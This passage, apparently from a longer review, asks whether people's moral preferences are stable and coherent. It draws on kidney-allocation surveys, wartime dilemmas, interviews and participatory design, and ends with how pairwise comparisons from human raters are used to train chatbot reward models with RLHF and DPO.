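Keswani and colleagues also trained a Bradley-Terry model for each person, with a neural network computing the scores, and tested it on answers left out of training. The error rate was 16 percentage points higher in the least stable group than in the most stable one. Some gap was inevitable, because if a person departs from their usual answers 20% of the time, even a model that always predicted the usual answer would be wrong 20% of the time.

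Two other results are harder to explain as random error around fixed scores. In the least stable group, for three of the four training sessions tested, the model's error rate rose with the number of questions since training. Across all participants, two models of the same person agreed less when they were trained on sessions further apart, though the correlation was only −0.12. So some people's way of deciding does seem to drift at least a little over a week or so.

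### Changing sides on sacrificial dilemmas

A forced choice shows which option a person picks but not how strongly they favour it. *How Stable are Moral Judgments?* (Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong, 2022) used ratings instead. Participants read six stories in which someone could cause one death to save five people. They rated each act from 1 ("definitely should do it") to 7 ("definitely should not do it"), with 4 for "neither". The researchers analysed ratings from 288 people who rated the stories twice, six to eight days apart, 241 of whom rated them a third time after another week.

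About half of the ratings changed between the first two rounds. On average, 14% crossed the midpoint, ranging from 8% to 20% across stories. Just over half of the participants changed sides on at least one story.

These reversals averaged about 3.6 points, so people often took a fairly firm position one week and the opposite position the next. A person who hardly cared might move only two points, from 3 to 5. We would expect larger reversals from someone who had strong considerations on both sides, if a different one came to mind each week. However, misreading the story could also produce a large reversal, and the researchers accept that measurement error may explain some of the changes.

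They also tested whether people had changed their minds for good reasons, in which case the new view should last. People who changed sides between the first two rounds were more likely than others to change sides again in the third. This suggests that many had not reached a new conclusion, although it doesn't show that most returned to their original view. In the third round, 16% of participants said they had changed their mind about a story after thinking about or discussing it. These participants accounted for only about 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds.

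### How much instability a score model predicts

Score models already predict that people will change their answers when two scores are close, so these changes don't necessarily count against them. Suppose someone's scores stay the same from one day to the next, and they pick Patient A 90% of the time and Patient B 10% of the time. The chance that two of their answers differ is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9, or 18%, because either answer could be the one that picks B.

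| Difference between the scores | Chance of picking A | Departs from usual answer | Two answers differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 73% | 27% | 39% |
| 2.2 | 90% | 10% | 18% |
| 4.6 | 99% | 1% | 2% |

The last two columns also show why the rates in different studies aren't directly comparable. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong counted differences between two answers, while the kidney researchers counted departures from a person's usual answer. Leaving aside ratings at the midpoint, a 14% chance that two answers differ corresponds to a departure rate of about 8%.

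The instability in the kidney studies is therefore consistent with random error around a fixed ranking. It fits value conflict just as well, since a person who is torn between two options and a person who is indifferent can both have a score difference near zero.

The average also doesn't show how much people differ. An average of 14% could mean that everyone departs from their usual answer 14% of the time, or that about a third of people answer at random with even odds and the rest never change. (Over 20 repetitions, a person answering at random gives their less frequent answer about 41% of the time on average.) Over 20 repetitions, individual rates would have a standard deviation of about 8 percentage points in the first case and about 20 in the second. Boerstler and colleagues observed a standard deviation of about 14 points on their controversial pairs, so people probably differ in how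 unstable they are, but less sharply than in the second case.

### What response times and trade-offs add

Response times help rule out careless clicking as the main reason people changed their answers. Careless answers should be quick, but in Boerstler and colleagues' second study, participants took longer when they went against their usual choice on the three controversial pairs. They averaged 11 to 14 seconds for those answers and 9 to 10 seconds when they kept to their usual choice. Looking only at slower answers didn't make people appear more stable either.

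Slow answers don't show that a person's values are in conflict. People also take longer to judge which of two lines is longer when the lines are nearly equal. A designer who believes in fixed scores can therefore explain slow answers as close calls. Slowness is some evidence against indifference, because someone who doesn't care has little reason to keep thinking, though they might be looking for a difference that would settle the question.

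The number of trade-offs has a similar problem. A hypothetical participant might weigh the eight features equally, so that each adds one point to the score of the patient it favours. If seven features favour one patient and one favours the other, the scores differ by 6, and the model predicts that the participant will depart from their usual answer less than 1% of the time. If four features favour each patient, the scores are equal and the predicted rate is 50%. Adding trade-offs brought the scores closer together, so the greater instability on those pairs doesn't show that the trade-offs had a separate effect.

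In Boerstler and colleagues' second study, choices were less stable when the patients' features were more evenly balanced, even though the number of differences was the same. The patients differed on all five features in one easy pair and in the three controversial pairs, which were the more evenly balanced ones. Instability was 1% on the easy pair and 12% to 14% on the controversial pairs. Participants were also more stable on the controversial pairs when their fitted weights put the two patients further apart, with a rank correlation of 0.54.

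Keswani and colleagues tried to separate several influences statistically and found that people who spread their weights over more features were less stable, even after allowing for the closeness of the scores. This could be a sign of conflict, since these people have more considerations to reconcile. But random answering could produce the same pattern, because a model fitted to random answers will assign small, meaningless weights to many features, and the person will appear to be using all of them.

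Those small weights also bring the scores closer together on every question. Part of the link between close scores and instability may therefore exist only because people who are erratic on some questions are erratic on others. Boerstler and colleagues rescaled everyone's weights to the same overall size to avoid this problem, and still found that close scores went with unstable answers.

A better test would keep the score difference constant and vary how much is at stake on each side. Suppose a participant gives a decade of life and a dependent child weights of 4 each, but an extra year on the waiting list and one drink a day only 0.2 each. In one pair, a decade of life favours A and a child favours B. In another, a year of waiting favours A and a drink favours B. The score difference is 0 in both pairs, so the model predicts that the participant's choices will be equally unstable. If the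 participant took much longer over the first pair, or said they were undecided only on that pair when the survey allowed it, that would be evidence of conflict that the scores don't capture.

### A strict consistency test in a wartime dilemma

The best evidence that people can turn conflicting moral values into a ranking comes from Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*. They asked 1,745 American adults to imagine a war that one country is certain to win. Bombing civilians on the losing side would end the war sooner and save soldiers on both sides. Participants chose how many civilians to sacrifice based on what felt morally right.

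Unlike a trolley problem, most of the scenarios allowed a compromise. In one, 6 million soldiers would die without any bombing, and killing 4 million civilians would save them all. Participants could choose either extreme or something in between, such as killing 2 million civilians to save 3 million soldiers. Each person judged 21 scenarios with different numbers, then judged them again with one fact about the war changed.

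The researchers tested a theory, associated with the psychologist Joshua Greene, that people feel an absolute prohibition on harming bystanders and can't weigh it against the number of lives saved. If this were true, compromises should be rare mistakes. But 71% of participants chose a compromise in at least one of their two sets of scenarios, and most of these people did so repeatedly.

To find out whether the compromises followed a ranking, the researchers used the generalized axiom of revealed preference, or GARP. Choices violate GARP if they imply both that x is at least as good as y and that y is better than x. The implication can be direct or can run through a chain of other options. Two of the scenarios show how this works, with all figures in millions:

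| Scenario | Civilians spared | Soldiers saved |
|---|---|---|
| First: chosen | 1 | 3 |
| First: rejected | 0 | 7 |
| Second: chosen | 0 | 6 |
| Second: rejected | 1 | 4 |

In the first scenario, this person considers sparing 1 million civilians and saving 3 million soldiers at least as good as sparing no civilians and saving 7 million soldiers. The first option must therefore be better than sparing no civilians and saving only 6 million soldiers. But in the second scenario, the person chooses to spare no civilians and save 6 million soldiers over sparing 1 million civilians and saving 4 million soldiers. This implies that sparing no civilians and saving 6 million soldiers is better than sparing 1 million civilians and saving only 3 million soldiers, which contradicts the first choice.

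The 21 scenarios allow up to 152 violations. Simulated participants who answered at random had a median of 61. Guzmán and colleagues also built simulated participants by drawing each answer separately from the real answers to that scenario. These simulated participants responded to the changing numbers just as the real group did, but their answers did not follow any single person's ranking. They had a median of 45 violations.

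Between 71% and 78% of the real participants had no violations, depending on the version of the story. People who always chose the same extreme pass automatically, so the compromisers are a more demanding test. Between 58% and 64% of them had no violations, and about 90% had seven or fewer. A single mistaken answer can create a violation. When the researchers took perfectly consistent participants and replaced one of their answers at random, only about 39% still had no violations.

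People's judgments also changed when the facts did. Participants gave more weight to the civilians when the soldiers had volunteered instead of being drafted, and less when the civilians had supported the war. Most of the people whose answers changed still had no coherence violations within each version.

These results seriously challenge the view that conflicting values leave people without a ranking. Most participants cared about both groups, and many balanced the two consistently as the numbers changed. If they had chosen at random which value to follow in each answer, they would have produced dozens of violations.

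The researchers go further and argue that only an intuitive system for weighing values could produce consistent compromises, since nobody could consciously keep track of up to 435 relations between options. But a simple habit could also produce them. With a continuous range of options, someone who always spared half the civilians and saved half the soldiers would never violate GARP, because their choices would fit a ranking by the number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved. This habit can't explain the average answer, because participants saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them. It could still explain some individuals' choices, and we could then learn little from their consistency about how they weigh lives.

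The pass rate might also understate how consistent people were by their own standards. The researchers defined the options by lives spared, but a person may care about how many civilians the bombing kills. In the example above, the person's first choice kills 1 million civilians and leaves 4 million soldiers to die, while their second kills 4 million civilians and saves every soldier. These choices count as a violation, but both can fit a ranking based on deaths.

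The larger limitation is that participants answered everything in one sitting of about 15 minutes, so the study provides no evidence of stability from one day to the next. It does provide good evidence of coherence and some indirect evidence that people were weighing values they really held.

### Choosing between values in the abstract

People's choices might be more stable when they compare the values themselves. *Measuring Value Choices* (Jacoby, 2011) studied this with the 2006 Cooperative Congressional Election Study, a survey of American adults. Before the election, participants saw short definitions of freedom, equality, economic security, social order and morality. They then picked the most and least important value in every possible set of three.

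Each answer implies three pairwise choices. Someone who names freedom as the most important of three values and equality as the least has ranked freedom above both of the others and the third value above equality. Each pair of values comes up three times across the ten sets, so Jacoby could check whether people made the same choice each time.

None of the 812 people with complete answers made the same choice all three times for all ten pairs. The most common result was full consistency on six pairs, compared with about two or three for random answers. Jacoby took the value that each person chose more often in each pair and found that about 70% of people had a complete ranking with no cycles. Coin tosses on ten separate pairs would produce such a ranking 12% of the time. The figure for random answers to sets of three is probably somewhat higher, because the three choices from each set can't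 form a cycle. In a similar survey from 2005, 88% of people had a complete ranking.

After the election, 652 people ranked the same five values directly. The typical correlation between a person's ranking and their earlier choices was 0.70, which is fairly strong. But for about 12% of people the correlation was negative, meaning that their ranking tended to reverse the order implied by their choices.

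Jacoby's results support the idea that many people have a rough order of political values. They don't show who is in conflict, because Jacoby's model, like a score model, doesn't distinguish ambivalence from indifference. A ranking of values also doesn't settle particular cases. Someone who always ranks freedom above equality may still be torn over a law that would restrict freedom slightly and reduce inequality a great deal.

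### When a third option changes the choice

Guzmán and colleagues' scenarios also left out the attraction effect, a common source of inconsistency. It occurs when people become more likely to choose an option after researchers add a decoy that is clearly worse than that option but not clearly worse than its rival. Suppose people are split between Patient A, who would gain 20 years of life, and Patient B, who would gain 10 and has a child. Researchers then add a third patient who is just like A but would gain only 18 years. If more people now choose A, no set of fixed scores can explain the change, because in a score model a new option can reduce the number of people who choose A but never increase it.

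Kelman, Rottenstreich and Tversky (1996), in *Context-Dependence in Legal Decision Making*, found attraction effects in people's decisions about hypothetical legal cases. They also found that people liked an option more when it was in the middle of the available range. Legal decisions involve moral considerations such as fairness and desert, so these effects aren't limited to shopping, but applying the findings to choices between patients requires a further inference.

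One explanation is that a torn person looks for a reason to choose. Patient A beats the decoy outright and Patient B doesn't, which seems to count in A's favour. Someone who already has a definite exchange rate between years and children doesn't need such a reason. But researchers usually measure attraction effects by comparing groups of people who saw different lists, so the results can't show which individuals were torn.

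Every option in the war dilemma that spared more civilians also saved fewer soldiers, so none could serve as a decoy. The participants' high pass rate therefore doesn't show that their rankings would have stayed the same if a decoy had been added. Pairwise surveys can't detect the decoy effect either, because they never show three options at once.

### Coherent on each day, different between days

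The results on coherence and instability can both be correct because the researchers tested different things. Suppose a person feels on Monday that a dependent child counts for seven years of a patient's life, and on Friday that a child counts for twelve. Patient A would gain ten more years than Patient B, but only B has a child. The person chooses A on Monday and B on Friday. A researcher who tested either day's answers would find that they fit a single ranking perfectly, while one who compared the two days would find that the person's answers changed, but only on close pairs, where the difference is between seven and twelve years.

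This person might have incomplete preferences and settle on one acceptable exchange rate for each session, or they might construct a new preference each time. Guzmán and colleagues favour something like the second explanation. They think people build a temporary ranking for each situation and lose it afterwards. Their evidence is that people switched to a different, equally coherent ranking when the story changed. They didn't test whether people would build the same ranking if they saw the same story again a week later.

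The tasks also differ in difficulty. The war dilemma requires one exchange rate, between civilians and soldiers, while comparing patients with eight features requires at least seven. A compromise in the war dilemma can express both values, but only one patient can have the kidney. The kidney researchers also deliberately repeated some pairs that divided opinion, so their instability rates for those pairs don't describe moral choices in general.

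Data from the kidney studies could help separate a temporary ranking from random error, because participants in the larger studies saw each repeated pair twice in the same session. Suppose a person picks A 90% of the time because of random error on every question. Two of their answers to the same pair will differ 18% of the time, whether they come from the same session or different ones. If the person instead adopts one exchange rate per session, and it favours A in 90% of sessions, their answers will never differ within a session but will differ 18% of the time between sessions. Keswani and colleagues have made their data public, so other researchers could make this comparison. They would have to allow for memory, since a session lasted only about 22 minutes and some participants may have recognised the pair and repeated their earlier answer.

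## Interviews and participatory design projects

In the repeated kidney surveys, people with stable answers tended to name more features as important than their choices seemed to reflect. Researchers can't tell from the choices whether these people dropped a feature on principle, overlooked it or ignored it to escape a conflict, but they can try to find out by having people talk while they choose.

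### Thinking aloud about three pairs of patients

For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani and colleagues interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Participants imagined joining a hospital committee to write new rules for allocating kidneys. They first discussed which features of a patient should count, then thought aloud as they chose between patients in three pairs.

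The researchers tailored the first pair to each participant by setting two features that the participant had just called relevant against each other. For example, someone who had named dependants and waiting time might see one patient with three dependants who had waited one year, and another with no dependants who had waited seven.

The other two pairs were the same for everyone and came from Boerstler and colleagues' study, in which many people had changed their answers to these pairs. Each patient had six features: years of life to gain, dependants, obesity level, years on the waiting list, past serious crimes and expected weekly working hours. In the third pair, one patient would gain ten years and had a dependant, while the other would gain twenty years and had none. This choice is almost the same as the one between Patient A and Patient B. Twelve of the 20 participants chose the patient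 with the dependant.

All three pairs were meant to be hard, and the sample was small and leaned liberal on social questions. The interviews are therefore good evidence that certain ways of deciding exist, but not of how common they are.

### How people reached an answer

Many participants began by simplifying the problem. One ignored a two-year difference in waiting time because it seemed minor next to five extra years of life. Three considered only whether a patient had dependants, not how many, and one of them explained that the suffering is enormous whether one child or two may lose a parent. Four counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because the interviewer had told them that patients on dialysis live for five to ten years on average. Half of the participants used such a threshold or otherwise transformed a feature before weighing it.

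When features still conflicted, eight people decided by a single important feature. Four others awarded points to the patients. One of the four gave three points to one patient and two to the other, then added that years of life and dependants should get extra weight.

A weighted sum describes the points method well, and researchers can adapt it to some other methods. If a person thinks a second dependant adds nothing, the model can record whether a patient has dependants instead of how many. Two participants said child dependants matter only when they are young, which a model can handle by combining two features of the same patient. With either change, the model still gives each patient one score.

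Other methods of choosing between patients don't fit any set of fixed scores. One participant put more weight on waiting time in the third pair than in the second because the patients in the third pair seemed more alike in other ways, so the value of a year's wait depended on who the other patient was. The same is true for people who ignore small differences, since they have to compare two patients to tell whether a difference is small.

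Such a method can even produce a cycle. One participant looked at years of life first and turned to dependants only if the years were close. Suppose that someone using this rule counts a gap of five years or less as close, and compares three patients who are otherwise alike:

| | Years to gain | Dependants |
|---|---|---|
| Patient x | 10 | 2 |
| Patient y | 14 | 1 |
| Patient z | 18 | 0 |

Patients x and y are four years apart in age, so the person chooses x, who has more dependants. They choose y over z for the same reason. But x and z are eight years apart, so the person goes by age and chooses z. Tversky looked for this kind of cycle in choices between gambles, and the person could explain each choice here.

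Nobody observed this cycle in the interviews, which had too few questions to reveal one. A person who saw it might well decide that the rule needed changing. But people in the interviews did use rules that can produce cycles, and they presented those rules as sensible ways to decide.

### Conflicts that the answers would hide

Some participants broke a tie without resolving the conflict behind it. On the third pair, one said they were "in a spot of indecisiveness" and decided by years of life. Another thought the positives and negatives cancelled out, and chose the patient who had waited longer. A third chose the patient with the dependant, reasoning that ten years could mean leaving behind a young adult rather than a child, but said "I wouldn't sleep well after making this decision."

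A survey would have recorded three ordinary choices. The first two remarks are direct evidence of the tie-breaking habits that could hide a conflict. But each person answered only once, so we don't know whether they would break the tie the same way again.

The interviews also revealed a conflict that is harder to detect, in which two values change the weight of the same feature in opposite directions. Many participants wanted to count dependants because a transplant for a patient who has them helps more people. Others thought this unfair to patients without children, and some saw merit in both arguments. If a person's concern for the family adds 3 points for a dependant and their concern for fairness subtracts 3, the fitted weight is 0, the same as for someone who thinks dependants are irrelevant.

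More comparisons between pairs of patients wouldn't tell apart the person's concern for the family and their concern for fairness, because the number of dependants affects both. Asking the person whether dependants should count, and why, might tell them apart.

Participants' reasons also affect what a designer can infer about new cases. Those who cared about waiting time gave at least three reasons: a long wait makes a transplant more urgent, it means the patient has suffered longer, or it earns the patient a place in the queue. Three people with these reasons could have the same fitted weight for waiting time. If better dialysis removed most of the danger and discomfort of waiting, only the person who cared about the queue would have a clear reason to keep that weight.

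A few participants didn't want a system to copy their choices. They worried that they were biased, for example that being parents made them favour patients with dependants, and hoped an AI could be more objective. This preference might be stable and coherent, but they didn't fully endorse it. A model that predicted their choices perfectly would reproduce the bias they wanted it to correct.

### Changing one's mind while explaining it

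Four of the 20 participants changed their opinion about a feature during the interview. Two did so when the interviewer asked why dependants should or shouldn't count. Another had said that working hours shouldn't matter, but began at the second pair to treat them as a sign of the patient's quality of life after the transplant. Keswani and colleagues interpret such changes as part of a learning process in which people construct their preferences.

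Six participants were unsure of their judgments, in some cases because they wanted more information about the patients. Missing information may therefore explain some inconsistent answers, in addition to error, indifference, value conflict and a change of mind. The descriptions gave the number of dependants without saying who they were, so the participant who worried about leaving a child had to imagine one. Somebody who pictures a young child on Monday and an elderly parent on Friday may choose different patients without making a mistake or changing their values. Averaging the two answers would combine answers to different questions. A designer can easily avoid this problem by saying who the dependants are.

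The interview may also have changed what people thought. In their review of the psychology, Flanigan and Si describe Philip Tetlock's view that people usually avoid complicated reasoning about their values, and do more of it when they have to account for their judgments. If so, an interviewer who asks for reasons may bring out a conflict that the person wouldn't have noticed alone. The interview would then be a poor guide to how people answer surveys, but it could still be a good guide to whether their preferences are settled, because a view that changes as soon as somebody asks for reasons hasn't passed the test of endorsement.

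A more serious worry is that the reasons people give may not be the ones that led to their choices. The psychologist Jonathan Haidt has argued that people often judge by quick intuition and supply reasons afterwards. Thinking aloud reduces this problem, since people start talking before they have chosen, but they could still lean towards one option early on without saying so. Keswani and colleagues accept that their analysis can't detect considerations that participants didn't mention.

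People were also poor at describing their own method in general terms. After the three choices, the researchers showed them five descriptions of how someone might decide, including going with one's gut and choosing the option one would regret least. Most felt that giving each feature a weight came closest to what they did. When the interviewer followed up, though, they could say which features counted for more but not by how much. This fits Mandler's doubt that people have exact exchange rates. Some also confused how they had decided with the policy they would recommend to a hospital. The two can differ, since a parent may favour parents but think a hospital shouldn't.

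### Counting signs of hesitation

Flanigan and Si went back to the transcripts to look for signs of indecision. They coded each of the 60 comparisons for five markers:

- an explicit statement of difficulty, such as "this is hard"
- self-correction, or a change of mind in mid-sentence
- a long back-and-forth between the two patients
- hedging before the choice, with phrases such as "I guess"
- discomfort at having to choose at all.

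Eighteen of the 20 participants showed at least one marker in their speech, and eight of them showed markers on two or more of their three comparisons. The other ten showed them on exactly one, so between 26 and 34 of the 60 comparisons had a marker. Nearly everyone therefore hesitated at some point, but participants answered about half of these deliberately hard questions without any of the listed signs.

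The researchers coded the transcripts by hand and with Claude Opus 4.6, a language model given the same definitions. Their description of the method doesn't include how often the two codings agreed. Good agreement would show that the definitions are clear enough to apply consistently, but not that the speakers were torn, because a person and a language model using the same definitions would share any flaw in them.

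Hedging is the weakest of the markers, since many people say "I think maybe" about things they are sure of. The interviewer had also told participants to share whatever was in their heads, even if they weren't yet sure how to answer, which encourages both hedging and back-and-forth. A fair test would include easy pairs, in which every feature favours the same patient. If someone hedged just as much on those, the hedging would be a habit of speech.

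The interviews contain a hint that difficulty makes a difference. The participant who used years of life first and dependants second decided quickly on the second pair, where every feature they cared about favoured the same patient. But this is one person, and the researchers hadn't planned the comparison.

Even real hesitation may come from value conflict, indifference or missing information. Discomfort at having to choose is better evidence of conflict, because an indifferent person has little reason to feel it. But someone with a clear view may also dislike deciding who gets a kidney. The coding can also miss conflict, because a person who is used to breaking ties with a particular rule may sound confident.

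Researchers could test the markers against evidence from outside the transcripts. They could repeat the same pairs a week later and see whether people reverse their answers more often where they had hesitated. They could also offer an "undecided" button and see whether people press it on those comparisons. Language models make such a study more practical because they can code thousands of transcripts. Until someone runs it, the recoding supports the claim that forced choices hide a good deal of hesitation, but it doesn't show how much of that hesitation comes from conflicting values.

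### Letting people judge the model

Interviews show how people decide, but they don't produce a working rule. In WeBuildAI, a project published in 2019, Min Kyung Lee and colleagues involved people in building a rule for deciding which organisations should receive donated food, a choice that often means trading efficiency against equity. Participants compared possible recipients in pairs, and the researchers trained a model on their answers. Participants could also write explicit rules, then compare their own rule with the learned model and choose between them.

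To see why this last step matters, imagine a volunteer who writes a rule that takes away one point for every ten minutes of driving and adds one point for every ten percentage points of poverty in the recipient's neighbourhood. The model learned from the volunteer's comparisons counts poverty three times as heavily. The two disagree about a delivery that could go to either of these charities:

| | Drive | Local poverty rate | Written rule | Learned model |
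|---|---|---|---|---|
| First charity | 10 minutes | 10% | 0 | 2 |
| Second charity | 30 minutes | 20% | −1 | 3 |

The written rule sends the food to the first charity and the learned model sends it to the second. If the volunteer prefers the learned model, they may have learned from the comparisons that they care more about poverty than they had thought. If they prefer the written rule, they may feel that sympathy for particular charities swayed their comparisons, and that a fair policy should be stricter. Either way, they are judging a rule after seeing what it does, which is closer to endorsement than choosing between two recipients is.

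A volunteer's choice between the two models is still limited evidence of a settled preference. The volunteer has to pick one even if they think both are wrong. They might choose the learned model because they trust computers, or their own rule because they wrote it. Someone torn between efficiency and equity can also be torn between two models that balance them differently. Offering "neither" as an answer and repeating the choice some weeks later would help with most of these problems.

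Both models in this example also score one recipient at a time, so they can't directly represent a value that concerns the whole pattern of deliveries. Designers can partly address this by adding a feature such as the time since a charity's last delivery. A volunteer who wants everyone to get a share can then favour whoever has waited longest. This works for taking turns, but a volunteer who wants a certain group of charities to receive a fixed share of the food, for example, would need to know how much the group has received so far.

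### When the choices on offer are the problem

In WeBuildAI and the kidney studies, researchers learn from people's judgments about options that someone else has chosen. Robertson and Salehi (2020), in *What If I Don't Like Any Of The Choices?*, object that this can misrepresent what people need. Their example is the San Francisco school district, where families ranked schools and an algorithm assigned places to satisfy those rankings as efficiently as possible. The district introduced the system in 2011, hoping for more diverse classrooms and fairer access to good schools. It voted to replace the system in 2018, after widespread complaints and evidence that segregation had worsened.

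A parent who ranks ten schools has in effect answered 45 pairwise comparisons at once. A ranked list rules out cycles and gives the parent no way to say that they can't rank two schools, so it looks coherent even if the parent's preferences aren't.

Robertson and Salehi interviewed parents and found that forming a list of schools was slow and frustrating. Families could choose from 72 elementary schools, and many parents toured several, searched disorganised websites and relied heavily on what other parents said. Many of them still staunchly defended their final list as the best reflection of their child's interests.

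That finding makes endorsement harder to test. People may stand by an answer because they have thought it through, or because they have committed themselves to it and want to justify the effort. In the kidney interviews, by contrast, some participants revised their views when an interviewer asked for reasons, possibly because they had not yet committed themselves. Asking people only whether they are happy with their answer is therefore a weak test of whether they endorse it. Researchers should also ask them to consider the other side before they commit themselves, or present the strongest objections afterwards.

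The main objection is that families' rankings depend on the options they have. A family without a car may put the nearest school first because no bus goes to the better one. Their list then looks the same as that of a family who cares little about academic quality. The district's African American Parent Advisory Council asked for good programmes in low-resource neighbourhoods, so that children wouldn't have to leave their communities to get a good education. Parents could not express this request by ranking the existing schools.

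A parent in this position may feel a real conflict between wanting a good school and wanting one close to home, but only because no nearby school is good. If the district improved the local school, the parent could have both and might find the choice easy. A designer who studies only the rankings will try to learn how much distance the parent would accept for a better education, and may never learn that the parent objects to having to make that trade.

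Kidney allocation differs in that no redesign of the question will save both patients when there is only one kidney. The objection still applies to the wider system, because someone torn over every pair may most want the hospital to find more donors.

Designers can reasonably reply to part of this that a district has to assign next year's pupils to the schools it already has, and that knowing how families rank those schools helps. Robertson and Salehi themselves say that individual preferences can be a useful signal. They cite WeBuildAI to support the view that collecting preferences can build trust when participants have roughly equal power and resources. These points justify using families' rankings to assign places, but not treating them as a full account of what families value.

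Robertson and Salehi also suggest letting families weight factors such as distance and language programmes instead of ranking schools, or give their views on the system's settings, such as whether siblings or neighbours should have priority. Weights would show a family's reasons more directly, although the kidney interviews suggest that many people would struggle to supply exact numbers. Somebody would also have to decide which factors to list, and Robertson and Salehi think the community should discuss this first.

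*The Participatory Turn in AI Design* (Delgado, Madaio and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 80 research papers on participatory AI and included interviews with 12 of their authors. It found that most projects consult people about particular settings of a system but don't let them make the important design decisions. The interviewed researchers often wanted more participation but lacked the time or money. Some projects also relied on human or algorithmic stand-ins for the people affected. An algorithmic stand-in may repeat a person's past answers accurately, but that isn't evidence that the person would still give those answers after reflection.

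Delgado and colleagues contrast methods that add up people's rankings with deliberation, in which small groups discuss the options with one another and with experts. Supporters of deliberation argue that rankings ignore how people learn and revise their opinions. For a person with conflicting values, discussion could supply a missing fact or an option that serves both values. It could also add social pressure, so a person who leaves with a firm view may not have resolved the conflict. Asking them again in private would help check whether they have.

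### When choices and reasons disagree

Talking to everyone is expensive, so some participatory systems ask people to choose among policies and write a short explanation. Siebert and colleagues (2022) and Liscio and colleagues (2025) have worked on systems that use both the choices and the explanations to estimate how much each value matters to a person. Flanigan and Si describe each value in this work as a text label, such as "Cost-Effectiveness", with a rank for each person. By their description, the model combines the values linearly to predict a choice among a few policies. Asking people to judge whole policies avoids one weakness of single-case comparisons.

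Participants' explanations help when several values would lead to the same choice. Suppose a city offers three heating plans, and the cheapest also causes the least disruption. A resident's choice of that plan doesn't show which of these advantages mattered, but a comment from the resident about noise and roadworks would.

The harder case is a resident who chooses the cheapest plan but writes only about protecting tenants, whom another plan would protect better. A system that infers priorities from the choice will rank cost first, while one that uses the explanation will rank tenants first and predict a choice the resident didn't make. The choice shows which plan the resident supported, but they may have misunderstood the plans. Their explanation is more specific, but people may prefer to write about values that sound admirable.

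The mismatch may also reflect a value conflict. The resident may care strongly about both cost and tenants, and have expressed one value in the choice and the other in the explanation. In that case, both are accurate but incomplete evidence of what the resident values, and neither should override the other. Flanigan and Si raise a related objection to the model itself. They argue that adding up ranked values always resolves the trade-off and so hides any conflict between the values.

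The system could instead show the resident the mismatch and ask about it. Someone who had misread a plan could correct the choice, and someone who had left cost out of the explanation could add it. A resident who still wanted to keep both the choice and the explanation would give the designer good evidence of a conflict. This adds only one question per mismatch, but it works only if the system lets the resident answer that they are torn.

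## Comparison data used to train language models

Developers train most chatbots partly on pairwise comparisons. They show paid workers, known as raters, two replies to the same message and ask which is better. Lambert describes the basic process, reinforcement learning from human feedback, in three steps. First, developers train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect comparisons and use them to train a reward model, which scores replies. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that score highly.

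### From one click to a trained model

Suppose a user has taken sleeping tablets every night for a year and wants to stop. Reply A gives a detailed schedule for reducing the dose. Reply B explains that stopping suddenly can be dangerous and that a doctor should plan the reduction. A rater thinks A is far more useful but worries that it could harm a reader with a different dose or illness. The rater is still torn but has to move on, and so clicks A.

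The training data now contain one entry, with A as the chosen reply and B as the rejected one. Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a quantity called the loss:

loss = −log P(A chosen over B)

The Bradley-Terry formula uses the scores of replies A and B to give the probability that a rater prefers A. If both replies start with the same score and the rater picks A, the loss is 0.69, and training raises A's score and lowers B's. The size of this adjustment depends only on the current scores and which reply the rater picked, so a torn rater has the same effect as a certain one.

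A single comparison also sets no limit on how far apart the two scores should be, because the loss keeps falling as the gap grows. The gap is limited mainly by opposite answers on similar pairs. If raters choose replies like A over replies like B 60% of the time, the best-fitting gap is about 0.4, whatever the reason for the split.

The last step can turn this small gap into a large difference in behaviour. The calculation is easiest to follow in direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues published in 2023. DPO skips the separate reward model and calculates each reply's score from the language model's own probabilities:

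score = β × log(probability after training / probability before training)

β controls how strongly the method discourages the model from moving away from its starting point. With β at 0.1, a common setting, a gap of 0.4 requires the ratio of A's probability to B's to grow about 58-fold. If the model originally produced the two replies equally often, it now produces A 98% of the time. Reinforcement learning with the same scores and an equivalent penalty has the same ideal solution, though real training may stop short of it.

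An indifferent rater has no reason to object to this result. The torn rater gets the riskier reply almost every time after choosing it in only 60% of comparisons. Setting β to 1 would preserve the 60:40 split, but the torn rater may also not want a chatbot that chooses at random between a dosing schedule and a referral.

Raters may not be expressing their own preferences. Lambert describes instruction documents that set out priorities and special cases in detail, and asks whether professional raters follow them or their own values. If the instructions put safety first, a rater who follows them will choose the safer response every time, even when torn between safety and another value. Those answers would be stable and coherent, but they would reflect the company's priority.

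### What happens to ties and slight preferences

Some surveys let raters say more than "A" or "B". Lambert gives two typical scales. One has five points, from A much better to B much better, with a tie in the middle. The other has eight points and no tie option, so the rater has to favor one reply. Anthropic's early work used the eight-point scale, then reduced each answer to a chosen and a rejected reply for training. Lambert describes this reduction as the most common practice.

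When Meta trained Llama 2, it tried to preserve how strongly people preferred one reply over another. Its loss function subtracted a margin from the gap between the two replies' scores. The margin was larger for stronger preferences, so clearly better replies ended up further ahead. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 after finding that it helped less as the amount of training data grew.

This kind of simplification can remove most of the data. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) studied whether people like a chatbot to use what it remembers about them. Participants compared replies to their own past questions on a five-point scale, giving 821 usable judgments, of which 148 were ties. The researchers trained and tested their reward model on only the 291 clear preferences, about a third of the total, because people were less consistent about slight ones.

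Dropping the remaining comparisons is a reasonable way to get cleaner data, but it probably removes many of the comparisons in which people felt conflicted. Keeping them wouldn't show which ones involved conflict, because neither of Lambert's scales has separate answers for conflict and indifference.

These examples don't show what the largest companies do now. Lambert calls collecting preference data one of the most opaque parts of the process. As of September 2026, Lambert knew of no open model released with fully open human preference data and the methods used to collect it. Many teams also replace some or all human raters with language models, and the balance between the two in the latest systems isn't public.

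### Rating helpfulness and harmlessness separately

Developers can ask a rater with conflicting values about each value separately instead of asking for an overall verdict. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes an early version of this approach at Anthropic. The researchers collected two sets of conversations. In one, raters asked for help and picked the more helpful reply. In the other, raters tried to provoke harmful replies and picked the more harmful one, which the researchers treated as the rejected reply.

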